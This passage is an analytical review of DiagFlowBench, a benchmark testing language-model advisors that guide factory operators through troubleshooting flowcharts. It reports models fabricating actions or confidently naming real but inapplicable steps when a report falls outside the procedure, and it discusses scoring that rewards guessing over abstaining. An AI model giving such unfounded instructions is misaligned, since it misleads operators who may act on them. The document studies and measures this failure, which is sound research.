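As the last section noted, some reports may fit a branch elsewhere in the chart. The scoring makes this problem worse, because the judge's instructions described every report as off-procedure, so a model that found the right branch had little chance of credit. Checking the 1,654 reports against their full charts would show how many fit another branch. The data are public, and the check would take some days.

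The boundary between abstention and forced mapping is also blurred. Suppose the operator at N1 mentions the squeal and the advisor replies, "Noted. Is the belt tension in the marked range?" Under the formal definition above, this is a forced mapping, because the reply names a real node, N1, that the squeal gave no reason to choose. But the reply also redirects the operator, which the judge's instructions count as abstention. The judge also isn't shown that N1 is the current node. FloCA, which keeps the graph in an external program, would respond to an unmatched report in much this way, so its score might be very bad or very good depending on how the judge interpreted its replies.

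To test the judge, the two doctoral students labelled 100 replies themselves. They had more to go on, since their screen showed the current node and its outgoing edges. Agreement is given as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.83 between the students and 0.79 between the judge and the students' final labels. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.79 would mean that the judge matched the final labels on about 90% of cases. Most of the disagreements were over whether to label a case as forced mapping or abstention, and hardly any concerned fabrication.

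Gil de Avalle and colleagues worked out how far these errors could move the results. The judge tended to overcount forced mapping in the models that did it most and undercount it in those that did it least. The largest correction, 8.7 points, would lower Qwen3 30B's rate from 67.4% to 58.7%. Llama 3.3's rate would rise by 3.9 points to 19.6%. The gap between the best and worst models would narrow from about 52 points to 39, which is still large.

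The corrections don't change the order of the models, but they assume the judge makes the same pattern of errors on all ten. The sample of 100 replies has only about ten from each model, which is too few to test that assumption. If the judge misread one model's phrasing more often than another's, models with similar rates could change order. Sampling error adds about two points either way to a rate like Gemini's, and probably more, because many reports come from the same charts. The four models between 25.6% and 29.3% are best treated as tied.

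The conversations are also synthetic, with one model generating every operator's messages, and the charts come from one company. Gil de Avalle and colleagues present the off-procedure conversations as a controlled stress test, which is a fair description.

The study also omits the flagship models of late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini were cheaper, faster versions even when they were new. The study tested no Claude model, which avoids the risk that a Claude judge would favour its own family. Stronger models may well force-map less, but the results don't directly show whether they do. The team has published the conversations, prompts and code, so a plant considering a newer model can run the test itself. The plant should probably run it twice, once with the original prompt and once with a clear instruction to decline.

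### Where forced mapping belongs among hallucinations

Whether forced mapping really falls outside the usual classifications of hallucination, as the DiagFlowBench paper claims, depends on the classification.

The most common classification of hallucinations separates factuality from faithfulness. In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) describe factuality hallucinations as conflicts with verifiable facts about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations as departures from the user's original input. When a model answers a report about a bearing with "Clean the tail roller", it contradicts no fact but departs from the user's input, so this kind of forced mapping fits under faithfulness. Developers of grounded systems can easily miss it because they tend to check whether the answer is faithful to the document, which this one is.

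The survey classifies agents' hallucinations differently, by the stage at which the error arises: reasoning, execution, perception, memorisation or communication. It describes reasoning hallucinations as plausible plans that are "logically flawed or unsupported", which fits forced mapping well. The model may have misunderstood the squeal as an answer about tension, which the survey would call a goal understanding hallucination, or it may have understood the squeal and planned badly. DiagFlowBench can't distinguish these cases because it records only the final reply, which looks the same in both.

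A scheme from May 2026 comes closer to the factory. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, studied agents that read sensor data, look for anomalies and prepare work orders. They had people label 225 records of such agents at work, called trajectories, covering 42 tasks and six models. Each step in a trajectory consists of a thought, an action and the observation that comes back. A hallucination occurs at a step when what the agent generates, *g*, meets this condition:

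*g* ⊭ *E* or *g* ⊭ *K* or *g* ⊭ role

*E* is the evidence gathered so far, *K* is the task specification with its constraints, and the role is what that agent has authority to do. To be consistent with the specification, *g* must satisfy the constraints and contain only what appears in *K* or follows from it.

If *K* is the conveyor procedure, the reply passes the content part of the test because "Clean the tail roller" appears in *K*, but it fails the constraint part because no permitted move leads from N1 to N4. A fabricated step, such as replacing the bearing, fails the content part. The definition therefore captures forced mapping as long as the checker treats the procedure as a set of rules about order and conditions, not just a list of approved steps.

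Badave and colleagues divide an agent's hallucinations into five types: factual (contradicting the data), referential (mentioning an observation or result that never occurred), logical (drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow), procedural (skipping, reordering or inventing a required step, or claiming that a step is complete when nobody did it) and scope (acting outside the agent's role).

Forced mapping has no type of its own in this scheme, and its label depends partly on how the model words the reply. Here the operator is at N1 and has reported only the squeal:

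| Reply | Likely type |
| --- | --- |
| Clean the tail roller. | Procedural: it skips two checks |
| Material has built up on the tail roller, so clean it. | Procedural and referential: nobody reported any build-up |
| A squeal means the tension is out of range, so adjust the tensioner. | Logical: the conclusion doesn't follow |
| Now that you've checked the tension, look for build-up on the roller. | Procedural: nobody has checked the tension |

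All four are forced mappings, and the operator would be wrong to act on any of them. Replies with two types are normal in this scheme. Of the trajectories in which reviewers found hallucinations, 48.7% had more than one.

Procedural hallucinations accounted for 38.5% of the failures that Badave and colleagues identified. This category includes both invented steps and forced mappings, in which the model returns a real step that doesn't fit, so the figure is not a rate of forced mapping alone. DiagFlowBench depends on the distinction between these two errors. A plant that used the single procedural category for its advisor's errors would need an extra label to tell them apart.

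Their labels also show that such errors are hard to recognise. Human reviewers found a hallucination in 68.3% of trajectories and a language model judge found one in 79.1%, but agreement between them was only moderate (kappa = 0.456). DiagFlowBench's judge did much better, but its task was far easier because it read one short reply at a time and was told in advance that the correct response was to decline.

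## Why a model picks a real but wrong step

DiagFlowBench records which step a model named, but not why. Gil de Avalle and colleagues suggest that models pick a wrong step because the operator's report shares words with the procedure, and because the instruction to name a next step competes with the instruction to decline. Research on other tasks suggests two more causes, that some systems give the model no way to decline and that training may reward giving an answer over admitting that there isn't one. Several of these causes could affect the same reply.

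### Shared wording

The results differ sharply between coverage gaps (symptoms with no branch), undocumented malfunctions and unrelated questions. All values are percentages of the reports in that category:

| Model | Forced mapping, coverage gap | Forced mapping, malfunction | Forced mapping, unrelated | Fabrication, coverage gap | Fabrication, unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | 24.0 | 11.8 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 9.5 |
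| Nemotron 3 Super | 31.4 | 20.7 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.1 | 16.5 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Mistral Small | 38.7 | 24.4 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 41.5 | 26.2 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.0 | 23.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.5 | 36.4 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.2 | 44.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 70.1 | 53.5 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 10.7 |
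| Qwen3 30B | 78.2 | 65.7 | 42.7 | 3.0 | 9.1 |

Every model force-mapped coverage gaps most often and unrelated questions least often. Fabrication showed the reverse pattern in eight of the ten models. When Llama 3.3 failed to abstain, its answer to a coverage gap was nearly always a real step, while its answer to an unrelated question was nearly always an action that wasn't in the chart. So a model that doesn't abstain seems to pick a nearby step if there is one.

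Gil de Avalle and colleagues conclude that lexical similarity, or shared vocabulary, drives forced mapping, because coverage gaps resemble the procedure's text most. But they don't publish a measure of overlap for each category, and the coverage gap scores lowest of the three printed examples on the Jaccard measure used earlier. That coverage gap, a scoring mark on a guide rail, has a similarity of 0.02 to the step the operator was on, and the only word they share is "the". The unrelated question scores 0.04, and the malfunction, the cracked insert, scores 0.15. Three examples are too few to show whether the conclusion is right, and other steps in those charts may share more words with the reports.

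The calibration figures in the paper's appendix allow a broader check. The team measured the word overlap between each operator turn and every node in its chart, and kept the highest score. About 71% of on-procedure turns scored at least 0.15, compared with only about 10% of off-procedure reports, a figure derived from the published precision and recall. Qwen3 30B force-mapped 67.4% of the off-procedure reports, so most of its errors must have been on reports with fairly low overlap. Shared words alone can't explain those errors, although a looser similarity in meaning still could.

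The categories differ in more than vocabulary. An operator who asks an unrelated question wants information, while a report of a symptom calls for advice on what to do next, which is what the prompt told the model to give. Coverage gaps are vaguer than malfunctions, so a model can more easily read one as a sign of something the chart does cover. Some gaps may even fit a branch elsewhere in the chart. At least one malfunction report revealed the answer by mentioning that the fault wasn't documented.

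### A test that would separate wording from meaning

To test whether wording matters by itself, researchers would have to change a report's words but keep its meaning. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) uses this design for multiple-choice exams, rewriting each question but leaving the answer options unchanged.

An operator at N1, the conveyor's tension check, could report the same off-procedure symptom as "The tail roller is squealing" or "Back drum's making a screech". The first has a similarity of 0.44 to N2's question about material on the tail roller, and the second shares no words with it. The chart, the current node and the earlier conversation would be the same for both. If models force-mapped the version worded more like another step's question more often across many such pairs, wording would be a cause. If the rates were equal, the category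 results would need another explanation. The team has published its 1,654 reports, so someone could test this by paraphrasing them, checking that the paraphrases still match no label, and sending both versions to the models.

Studies of other problems give mixed hints. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), models correctly refused unanswerable legal questions 95.0% of the time when given random passages and 74% to 77% of the time when given passages on the right topic. Wording and topic also changed together in that study, so either could explain the difference.

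*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) tested the effect of wording on fine-tuned models that misbehave on questions paired with ones from their training. Paraphrasing had little consistent effect for questions about physical safety. For questions about gender equality, it substantially reduced the Qwen models' misbehaviour but didn't eliminate it. Wording contributed to the misbehaviour there, but it wasn't the main cause.

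### When the details fit but the purpose doesn't

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from models that call software tools. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and one tool that couldn't answer it. In their example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, and the only tool checks Nintendo Switch games. The question supplies the game title and region that the tool needs, but the model should still decline to call it because it doesn't cover the PlayStation Store.

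Earlier tests mostly paired questions with tools at random. Liu and colleagues tested five models on random pairs, and the models called a useless tool at most 0.16% of the time. On the team's own dataset of 5,050 pairs, where the question's details always fitted the tool's slots, the models did so 10.5% to 41.9% of the time. The rate rose to as much as 90.4% when the team added four more slots to the tool and a detail to the question to fill each one.

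Random pairs differ in topic as well as in fit, so the first comparison doesn't isolate the cause. In a second experiment, which comes closer, the team kept the question and the tool's purpose but replaced one slot with another that the question didn't fill. Wrong calls fell by 58% for Qwen3-8B and 83% for Watt-Tool, a model trained specifically for tool use.

They also tested text similarity by writing details from the question into the tool's description and removing the matching slots. When they moved four slots this way, average similarity between the two texts rose from 0.52 to 0.63, yet wrong calls fell in all five models, for example from 90.4% to 71.0% for Qwen3-14B. The change both raised similarity and removed slots, so it can't show that similarity has no effect, but it does show that having slots for those details mattered more.

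Liu and colleagues then examined the models' attention weights, which control how information passes from one part of the input to another. Some weights mattered most when the model refused a tool with the wrong purpose, and others when it called a tool because the details fitted. Strengthening the first group and weakening the second reduced wrong calls by an average of 45.6 percentage points. The models evidently had some information that the tool was wrong, but the matching details outweighed it.

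Something similar could happen at N1, where the question is whether belt tension is in range. Suppose the operator reports, "Bearing temperature's well out of range." The report has the form of a "no", but the operator measured bearing temperature instead of belt tension.

The comparison with tool use is an analogy, and DiagFlowBench offers some evidence against it. Its malfunction reports name a specific part or reading, so they should be the easiest to fit into the form of an answer, but models force-mapped them less often than the vaguer coverage gaps. The tasks also differ, because a flowchart step has no slots to fill and the advisor chooses among about thirty steps instead of deciding whether to use one tool.

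The tool study ran the same models with and without a chain of thought, a comparison DiagFlowBench lacks. Wrong calls fell from 47.2% to 30.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 50.8% to 29.2% for Qwen3-14B when the models wrote out their reasoning first. So the low abstention rate of the reasoning model Qwen3 30B is weak evidence that reasoning causes forced mapping. Larger models did no better. Qwen3-32B called the wrong tool more often than Qwen3-8B (62.2% against 53.4%).

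Stronger models also make this error. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when every available tool was irrelevant, leading models responded correctly 80.2% of the time on average, while error rates for open models reached 37.5%. The benchmark behind these figures is generous because it counts any reply without a readable tool call as a correct refusal. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a model that scored 100% under this rule but 87.5% when tool calls were parsed more leniently.

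A model can also leave a tool unused without correctly judging that it isn't needed. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested models on questions they could answer unaided, while offering them a tool they didn't need. Flash-Lite used the tool in only 7.8% of trials, but the share of questions it answered fell by 76 percentage points. An advisor could likewise avoid wrong steps by declining reports that the procedure covers, so a low rate of forced mapping means little unless step accuracy is reported too.

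### Instructions that compete

DiagFlowBench's prompt requires exactly one next action on every turn. The prompt in the paper's current version also includes a rule missing from the version described earlier: if the observation corresponds to no node, "do not suggest a procedure step". The main results are identical in both versions, so it isn't clear which wording the ten models received. Even with the extra rule, the prompt's instructions conflict when an operator reports a squealing bearing, because the model must give a next action but must not suggest a procedure step.

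To measure the effect of this conflict, Gil de Avalle and colleagues rewrote the prompt as a choice. The model could either suggest a step, if the observation corresponded to one, or abstain and explain briefly that the report fell outside the procedure. They reran the off-procedure turns with the three models that had abstained most often:

| Model | Forced mapping, original prompt | Forced mapping, choice prompt | Fall in points |
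| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | 15.7% | 9.0% | 6.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 22.1% | 11.6% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 11.4% | 14.2 |

Rewriting the prompt removed roughly half of the forced mappings. The models and the reports were the same, so the original prompt must have caused much of the error. The three models' results also became much more similar, which suggests that some of the earlier difference came from how they resolved the conflict rather than how well they recognised an uncovered report.

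The experiment can't show which change to the prompt helped, because four were made at once. The new prompt made the demand for a step conditional, listed abstention as an option, gave examples of reports the procedure doesn't cover, and told the model how to word a refusal. Anyone fixing a plant's prompt would need to know which of these matters.

The paper calls the remaining 9.0% to 11.6% an intrinsic bias and the practical limit of prompting. One rewritten prompt is too little evidence for either claim. For example, a prompt that made the model quote the matching label before naming a step might do better. Some of the remainder may also come from the scoring problems described earlier.

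The wording of the rule may partly explain the error. Both prompts are about whether an observation "corresponds" to a node, but under the benchmark's definition the observation must entail a label at the current step. In ordinary English, a scratch on a guide rail corresponds to a step about inspecting the guide rail, even if it doesn't answer any question at that step. A model that read the rule this way would produce a forced mapping while following its instructions.

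The team ran the choice prompt only on off-procedure turns, so the results don't show whether the models also began to decline reports that the procedure covers. The seven models that abstained less often might have improved more or hardly at all.

The category results also show that the model doesn't always give a step when the prompt demands one. With the original prompt, GPT-OSS 120B abstained on 98.5% of unrelated questions and 38.6% of coverage gaps. The same instruction applied to both, so its effect must depend on something about the operator's report.

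The tool study supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues added a line asking the model to point out when no tool could be used. Wrong calls fell by an average of 11.2 points across all five models and all versions of the dataset, but hardly changed for the two models trained specially for tool use.

### No way to decline

Some developers go further than instructing the model and block any output that isn't on a list of valid answers. This method, constrained decoding, works on the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible continuation. The software sets the probability of every invalid option to zero and scales up the rest until they add up to 1. If *V* is the set of valid options, the new probability of an option *v* in *V* is

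*q*(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / Σ<sub>*u* ∈ *V*</sub> *p*(*u*)

as *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) sets out. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the sum on the bottom the feasible mass. The smaller it is, the more the restriction distorts the model's original distribution.

Suppose the operator at N1 reports the squeal, and the model's unrestricted probabilities are those in the second column. The numbers are invented.

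| Reply | Unrestricted | Steps only | Steps or abstention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstain | 0.60 | blocked | 0.75 |
| An action outside the document | 0.20 | blocked | blocked |
| N4, clean the tail roller | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| All other steps together | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

When only steps are allowed, the valid options have a combined probability of 0.20 before rescaling, so N4 rises from 0.15 to 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. This increase comes only from the rescaling, and anyone who read the 0.75 in a log as confidence that the roller needs cleaning would be misled. The model can no longer fabricate a step, but every reply to an off-procedure report is now a forced mapping. When abstention is also allowed, the valid options total 0.80 and abstention remains the most probable.

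The arithmetic applies to a plant that adds constrained decoding as an extra safeguard against invented steps. None of this explains the DiagFlowBench results, which include fabrication and abstention because Gil de Avalle and colleagues used prompting alone and did not restrict the models' output.

Adding one approved phrase for abstention may not be enough. A model can decline in many ways, so the 0.60 might be spread over "The procedure doesn't cover this", "Ask the maintenance lead" and dozens of others. If the approved phrase accounts for only 0.10 of the 0.60, the valid total is 0.30. N4's share of that total is 0.50 and abstention's is 0.33, so the wrong step is the most likely output.

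Real decoders add another distortion because they apply the restriction one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with a rule that allows 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. A model that gives them equal probability should produce each one 1/17 of the time. But a decoder that gives 0 and 1 equal chances as the first digit will produce 00000 half the time, because no other allowed string starts with 0. A decoder could likewise choose a procedure step too often because its first word looks likely.

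In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) measured what models do when they have the option to reject every tool on the list. He took 200 questions, removed the right tool from each list of candidates, and prompted three small Qwen3 models to name a tool or answer "None" under three conditions. In the first, the models could write freely. In the second, they had to stop after one line. In the third, the software also restricted that line to one of the ten tool names or "None".

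The restricted condition clearly lowered correct abstention compared with free writing in four of six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, and clearly raised it in none. The restriction also made the models better at picking the right tool when there was one, so a developer who tested only questions with an answer would see an improvement.

Some of the loss came from the one-line limit rather than the list of names. For the smallest model working in Korean, the limit lowered the score by 20.0 points and the list raised it by 19.5. Lee found that, of 698 abstentions the list had turned from wrong to right, 545 had previously been unreadable replies. So the list mostly fixed the format and did little for the model's judgement. Lee tested only models of up to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

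A form with required fields can have a similar effect without any change to the decoder. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed 13 models a social media post with counts of likes and replies but no text from the replies, and asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in all 40 trials when the form required an answer and had no option for insufficient evidence. It never did so when the form included that option, and did so in 1 of 40 trials when it answered in free prose.

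Usman argues that the form causes the invention. This explanation holds for GPT-5.5 but is weaker for the nine open models, which invented reactions in 65% to 100% of trials when they answered in prose, with no form to fill in. Giving them the extra option seldom helped. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, broke the required format in all 40 trials to explain that it couldn't fill in the form. The samples are small, and the work is a preprint by one person.

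On a second task, GPT-5.5 filled in forms about customer calls that had no transcripts. It had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, and it invented one in 20 of 20 trials. It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in that box. An advisor's interface that offers a drop-down list of steps resembles the mood field, while one that lets the model write a sentence resembles the quotation field.

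Enforcing a format seems mostly harmless when the input contains the answer. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that enforcing a format changed the accuracy of extracted values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points in three models. Tests where the input contains the answer can't show how the format affects abstention.

### Choosing the least wrong option

Models also have trouble rejecting every listed answer, even when the question explicitly allows it. Several studies replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", making that the right answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that accuracy fell from about 63.2% to 28.5%. Extra training on such questions raised it to 57.7%.

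*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that a model may compare the options with one another and pick the best without checking whether it is good enough. In the paper's tests, only GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini got more than 48.5% of such questions right.

This describes forced mapping well. "Clean the tail roller" may be the closest match for a report of a squealing bearing because it concerns the right roller, and a model that only ranks steps would choose it.

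The comparison has limits. An exam question normally has a correct answer among its options, so it is reasonable to assume one exists, and "none of the above" is just another option in the list. An operator's report may not match any step in the procedure, and the advisor declines in its own words. These tests also used models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o Mini was one of the exceptions in the exam study but force-mapped half of the coverage gaps in DiagFlowBench, so doing well at one task doesn't seem to guarantee doing well at the other.

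### Training that rewards an answer

The last explanation comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests teach models to guess. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy whenever *p* is above zero.

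Under such a test, a model that gave N4 a 15% chance of being right should name N4. A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues suggest a penalty of *t* / (1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence the tester wants before the model answers. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t* / (1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points, and naming N4 would score −7.5 on average.

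A review of ten popular benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. The same scoring rewards systems that answer from documents for guessing when the documents don't contain the answer. Flowchart datasets such as FloDial and PFDial have this bias more strongly, because every turn has a correct step and a model trained or scored on them gains nothing by declining to answer.

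Human ratings may have the same effect. Developers often train models using a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a reply. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model's scores reflect that preference.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model will make errors about arbitrary facts it has rarely seen. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. This result has less bearing on forced mapping, because in DiagFlowBench the relevant facts are in the prompt and the model doesn't have to remember them.

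The scoring argument is mathematically sound, but it shows only which behaviour would earn the highest score. It doesn't measure how much of any real model's behaviour comes from such tests. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model under both scoring rules and compare the results on reports the procedure doesn't cover.

Fine-tuning can change how readily a model declines. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples from their own dataset, wrong calls on the basic version fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, though the test questions closely resembled the training ones. *Small agents should know what their tools do* indicates that training a model to decline for one reason doesn't teach it to decline for another. Adding examples in which the model declines because a tool is missing left the number of times it declined unchanged at 180 on one set of 240 irrelevant requests,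 and reduced it from 656 to 586 on a second set of 884.

Incentives that apply across the industry also can't explain why models differ so much. Forced mapping in DiagFlowBench varied more than fourfold between models, although the six companies that built them presumably care about the same leaderboards. Usman found a similar spread among one company's models. On the social media form with required answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 never invented a reaction, Opus 4.8 did so in 13% of trials and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%. He attributes this to differences in training, which is plausible, but he had no access to the training data. The results of the two Qwen3 models in DiagFlowBench are harder to explain that way, because they were very different even though the models probably had similar training.

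## What a wrong step does to the rest of the conversation and to the operator

A forced mapping can do harm because the wrong step stays in the conversation, where the model rereads it before every later reply, and because the operator may carry it out.

### The turn after a mistake

In DiagFlowBench, the operator returns to the script after each off-procedure report. Gil de Avalle and colleagues measured how often a model that had just force-mapped or fabricated then named the correct next step. This recovery rate ranged from 1.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 9.1% for GPT-4o Mini. In conversations with no off-procedure reports, the ten models named the correct step on 70.1% to 85.0% of turns.

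The team also tested whether models that had correctly abstained would keep declining on the next turn. Wherever they could calculate a rate, models wrongly declined the next valid report at most 0.5% of the time. They conclude that conversations resume cleanly after an abstention but collapse after an error.

The second check misses a model that abstains correctly and then names the wrong step, because that model has not wrongly declined. A fair comparison would use step accuracy after correct abstentions, which the paper doesn't report. If that figure were around 75%, the model's error would look like the cause of the collapse. If it were 20%, the off-procedure report would account for most of the collapse, however the model had replied.

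The recovery rates are also strangely low. Picking a step at random from a chart of 31 nodes would be right about 3% of the time. Gemini was right less often than that, even though the operator had just given an answer that matched a label.

One possible reason is that the model is a step ahead of the script. Suppose the conveyor operator at N1, the tension check, reports the squealing bearing, and the model replies with N2, "Is material built up on the tail roller?" The script then has the operator say "Tension's in range", as if the model had never replied. The correct next step is N2, but the model has just given it and may well go on to N4 or N5. The scoring doesn't distinguish a model that is one step ahead from one that is completely lost. This explanation is a guess based on the design, and reading a few dozen transcripts would test it.

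A real operator would react to a wrong instruction rather than carry on as if nothing had been said. Some would clean the roller and report back, which would take the job down the wrong branch of the procedure. Others would ask what the roller has to do with the squeal, which would give the model a chance to correct itself. The model could therefore recover from a wrong step better or worse in a plant than in the benchmark.

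### How much selection can explain

An error that follows a failure was not necessarily caused by it, because the turns after failures are not a random sample. A model that has already lost track of the procedure may match the operator's report to a step that doesn't cover it, then miss the next step for the same reason.

Some arithmetic limits how much this can explain. Let *F* be the share of off-procedure reports on which the model fails, *R* its recovery rate, and *A* its accuracy after a correct abstention. Its accuracy over all the turns that follow off-procedure reports is then

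*F* · *R* + (1 − *F*) · *A*

If the reports did no damage, this should roughly equal the model's accuracy in clean conversations, however the failures were distributed. *A* is unknown, but it can't exceed 100%, and putting in 100% gives the highest accuracy the model could have had on those turns:

| Model | Failed to abstain (*F*) | Recovery (*R*) | Highest possible accuracy on the next turn | Accuracy in clean conversations |
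| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 30B | 72.5% | 1.9% | 29% | 70.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 60.5% | 7.8% | 44% | 79.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 45.3% | 1.3% | 55% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 41.7% | 9.1% | 62% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 35.1% | 5.0% | 67% | 73.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.3% | 6.2% | 68% | 82.8% |
| Mistral Small | 32.9% | 4.8% | 69% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.0% | 1.0% | 72% | 84.0% |
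| Nemotron 3 Super | 26.2% | 3.0% | 75% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.7% | 4.4% | 82% | 85.0% |

For nine of the ten models, even perfect accuracy after every abstention would leave the total below the clean rate. Selection can't account for the whole gap, so something does go wrong after off-procedure reports, whether in the models or in the scoring. (The calculation assumes that a normal turn follows each report and is no harder than average. Some reports come back to back, so it is approximate.)

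The same appendix reports that step accuracy was higher after off-procedure reports than before them, which is hard to reconcile with this. The team dismisses the rise as a selection effect, because later turns have more context, and doesn't give its size. But Qwen3 30B can't have been right on more than about 29% of the turns immediately after a report. Its overall accuracy after reports could have risen only if the comparison includes later turns and the model soon returned to the correct step. Such a quick recovery would conflict with the paper's description of an error cascading through the conversation.

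The benchmark allows a better test because each turn after a failure has a counterpart in the conversation's clean twin, with the same chart, node and answer. If a model got 75% of those turns right in the clean twins but 3% after its own errors, hard charts would not explain the difference.

### Errors that stay in the conversation

The results in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) led Gil de Avalle and colleagues to expect that models would recover badly. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split 600 instructions into pieces and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes. Across 15 models, scores averaged 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once. Models that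 got all the pieces in a single message kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording accounted for little of the drop.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The team ran every conversation ten times, and a model's good runs (its 90th percentile) got only 16% worse, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

Laban and colleagues conclude that models which take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover". Their main experiment varied how the information arrived, not whether the model had made an error, so it is better evidence that models get lost than that they do not recover. They also found that models tended to answer too early and then rely on their wrong answers. When each turn repeated everything the user had said so far, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1% to 65.3%, still far below the 93.0% it reached with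 the full instruction.

In a follow-up, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of a model's earlier replies. They ran the same kinds of task on five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They then replaced all the model's earlier replies in the finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. If the earlier replies had been making the last answer worse, its score should have risen, but it rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

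In some conversations, one reply mattered much more than average. Li and colleagues picked 237 conversations that had gone badly and blanked one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one of these changes improved the result, though most changes made no difference. Some of the improvements would probably have come from rerunning the conversations unchanged, since Laban and colleagues found that results vary even with the models' randomness setting at zero.

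The clearest evidence that earlier errors cause later ones comes from experiments that plant errors in the conversation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted mistakes into a model's history during a long task. The more mistakes it inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The paper calls this effect self-conditioning, and larger models showed it too. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions after showing them wrong answers. More than 75% of their wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the conversation. An advisor that has wrongly recommended cleaning the roller may likewise keep recommending it.

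A model can recognise a mistake and still do worse because of it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a faulty draft solution to a number puzzle and looked only at cases where the model had correctly judged the draft wrong. The Nemotron models partly recovered, and some scored higher than they had with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still scored much lower. So when an advisor apologises for a wrong step, the operator can't assume that its next step will be right.

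In a system that searches for its documents, a long conversation can also make the search worse. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, turned 750 questions into conversations and tested them with ten models and seven search methods. Answers were 11.7% worse than for the complete question when the system searched with everything the user had said, and 16.3% worse when it searched with only the latest message. The search method that did best on complete questions declined the most. An operator's fourth message might be just "still squealing", which is a poor search query.

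These studies make it believable that a wrong step in the history causes further errors, but they don't suggest that it does so more than nine times in ten, which is what the DiagFlowBench rates would imply. None of them used a flowchart. The low recovery rates are probably due in large part to the scripted operator.

### Finding the misunderstanding

Recovery is easier when the user says that something is wrong. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, built a method called Loci that starts from a rejected proposal and works out which of the assistant's earlier interpretations is the likeliest culprit. It keeps a list of things the user might want and a probability *b*(*x*) for each one, *x*. Let *k*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) be 1 if interpretation *i* leaves *x* possible and 0 if it rules *x* out. The chance that interpretation *i* was wrong is then

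*c*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *b*(*x*) · (1 − *k*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*))

For the conveyor, the list would hold the possible causes of the drift. Suppose the advisor took "tension's about right" to mean in range, took "roller looks ok" to mean no build-up, and had the operator re-align the pulley. The belt still drifts, which rules out the pulley. If the probability is now 0.7 for build-up and 0.3 for a slack belt, the advisor's reading of "roller looks ok" scores 0.7 and its reading of the tension answer scores 0.3, so the roller is the first thing to recheck.

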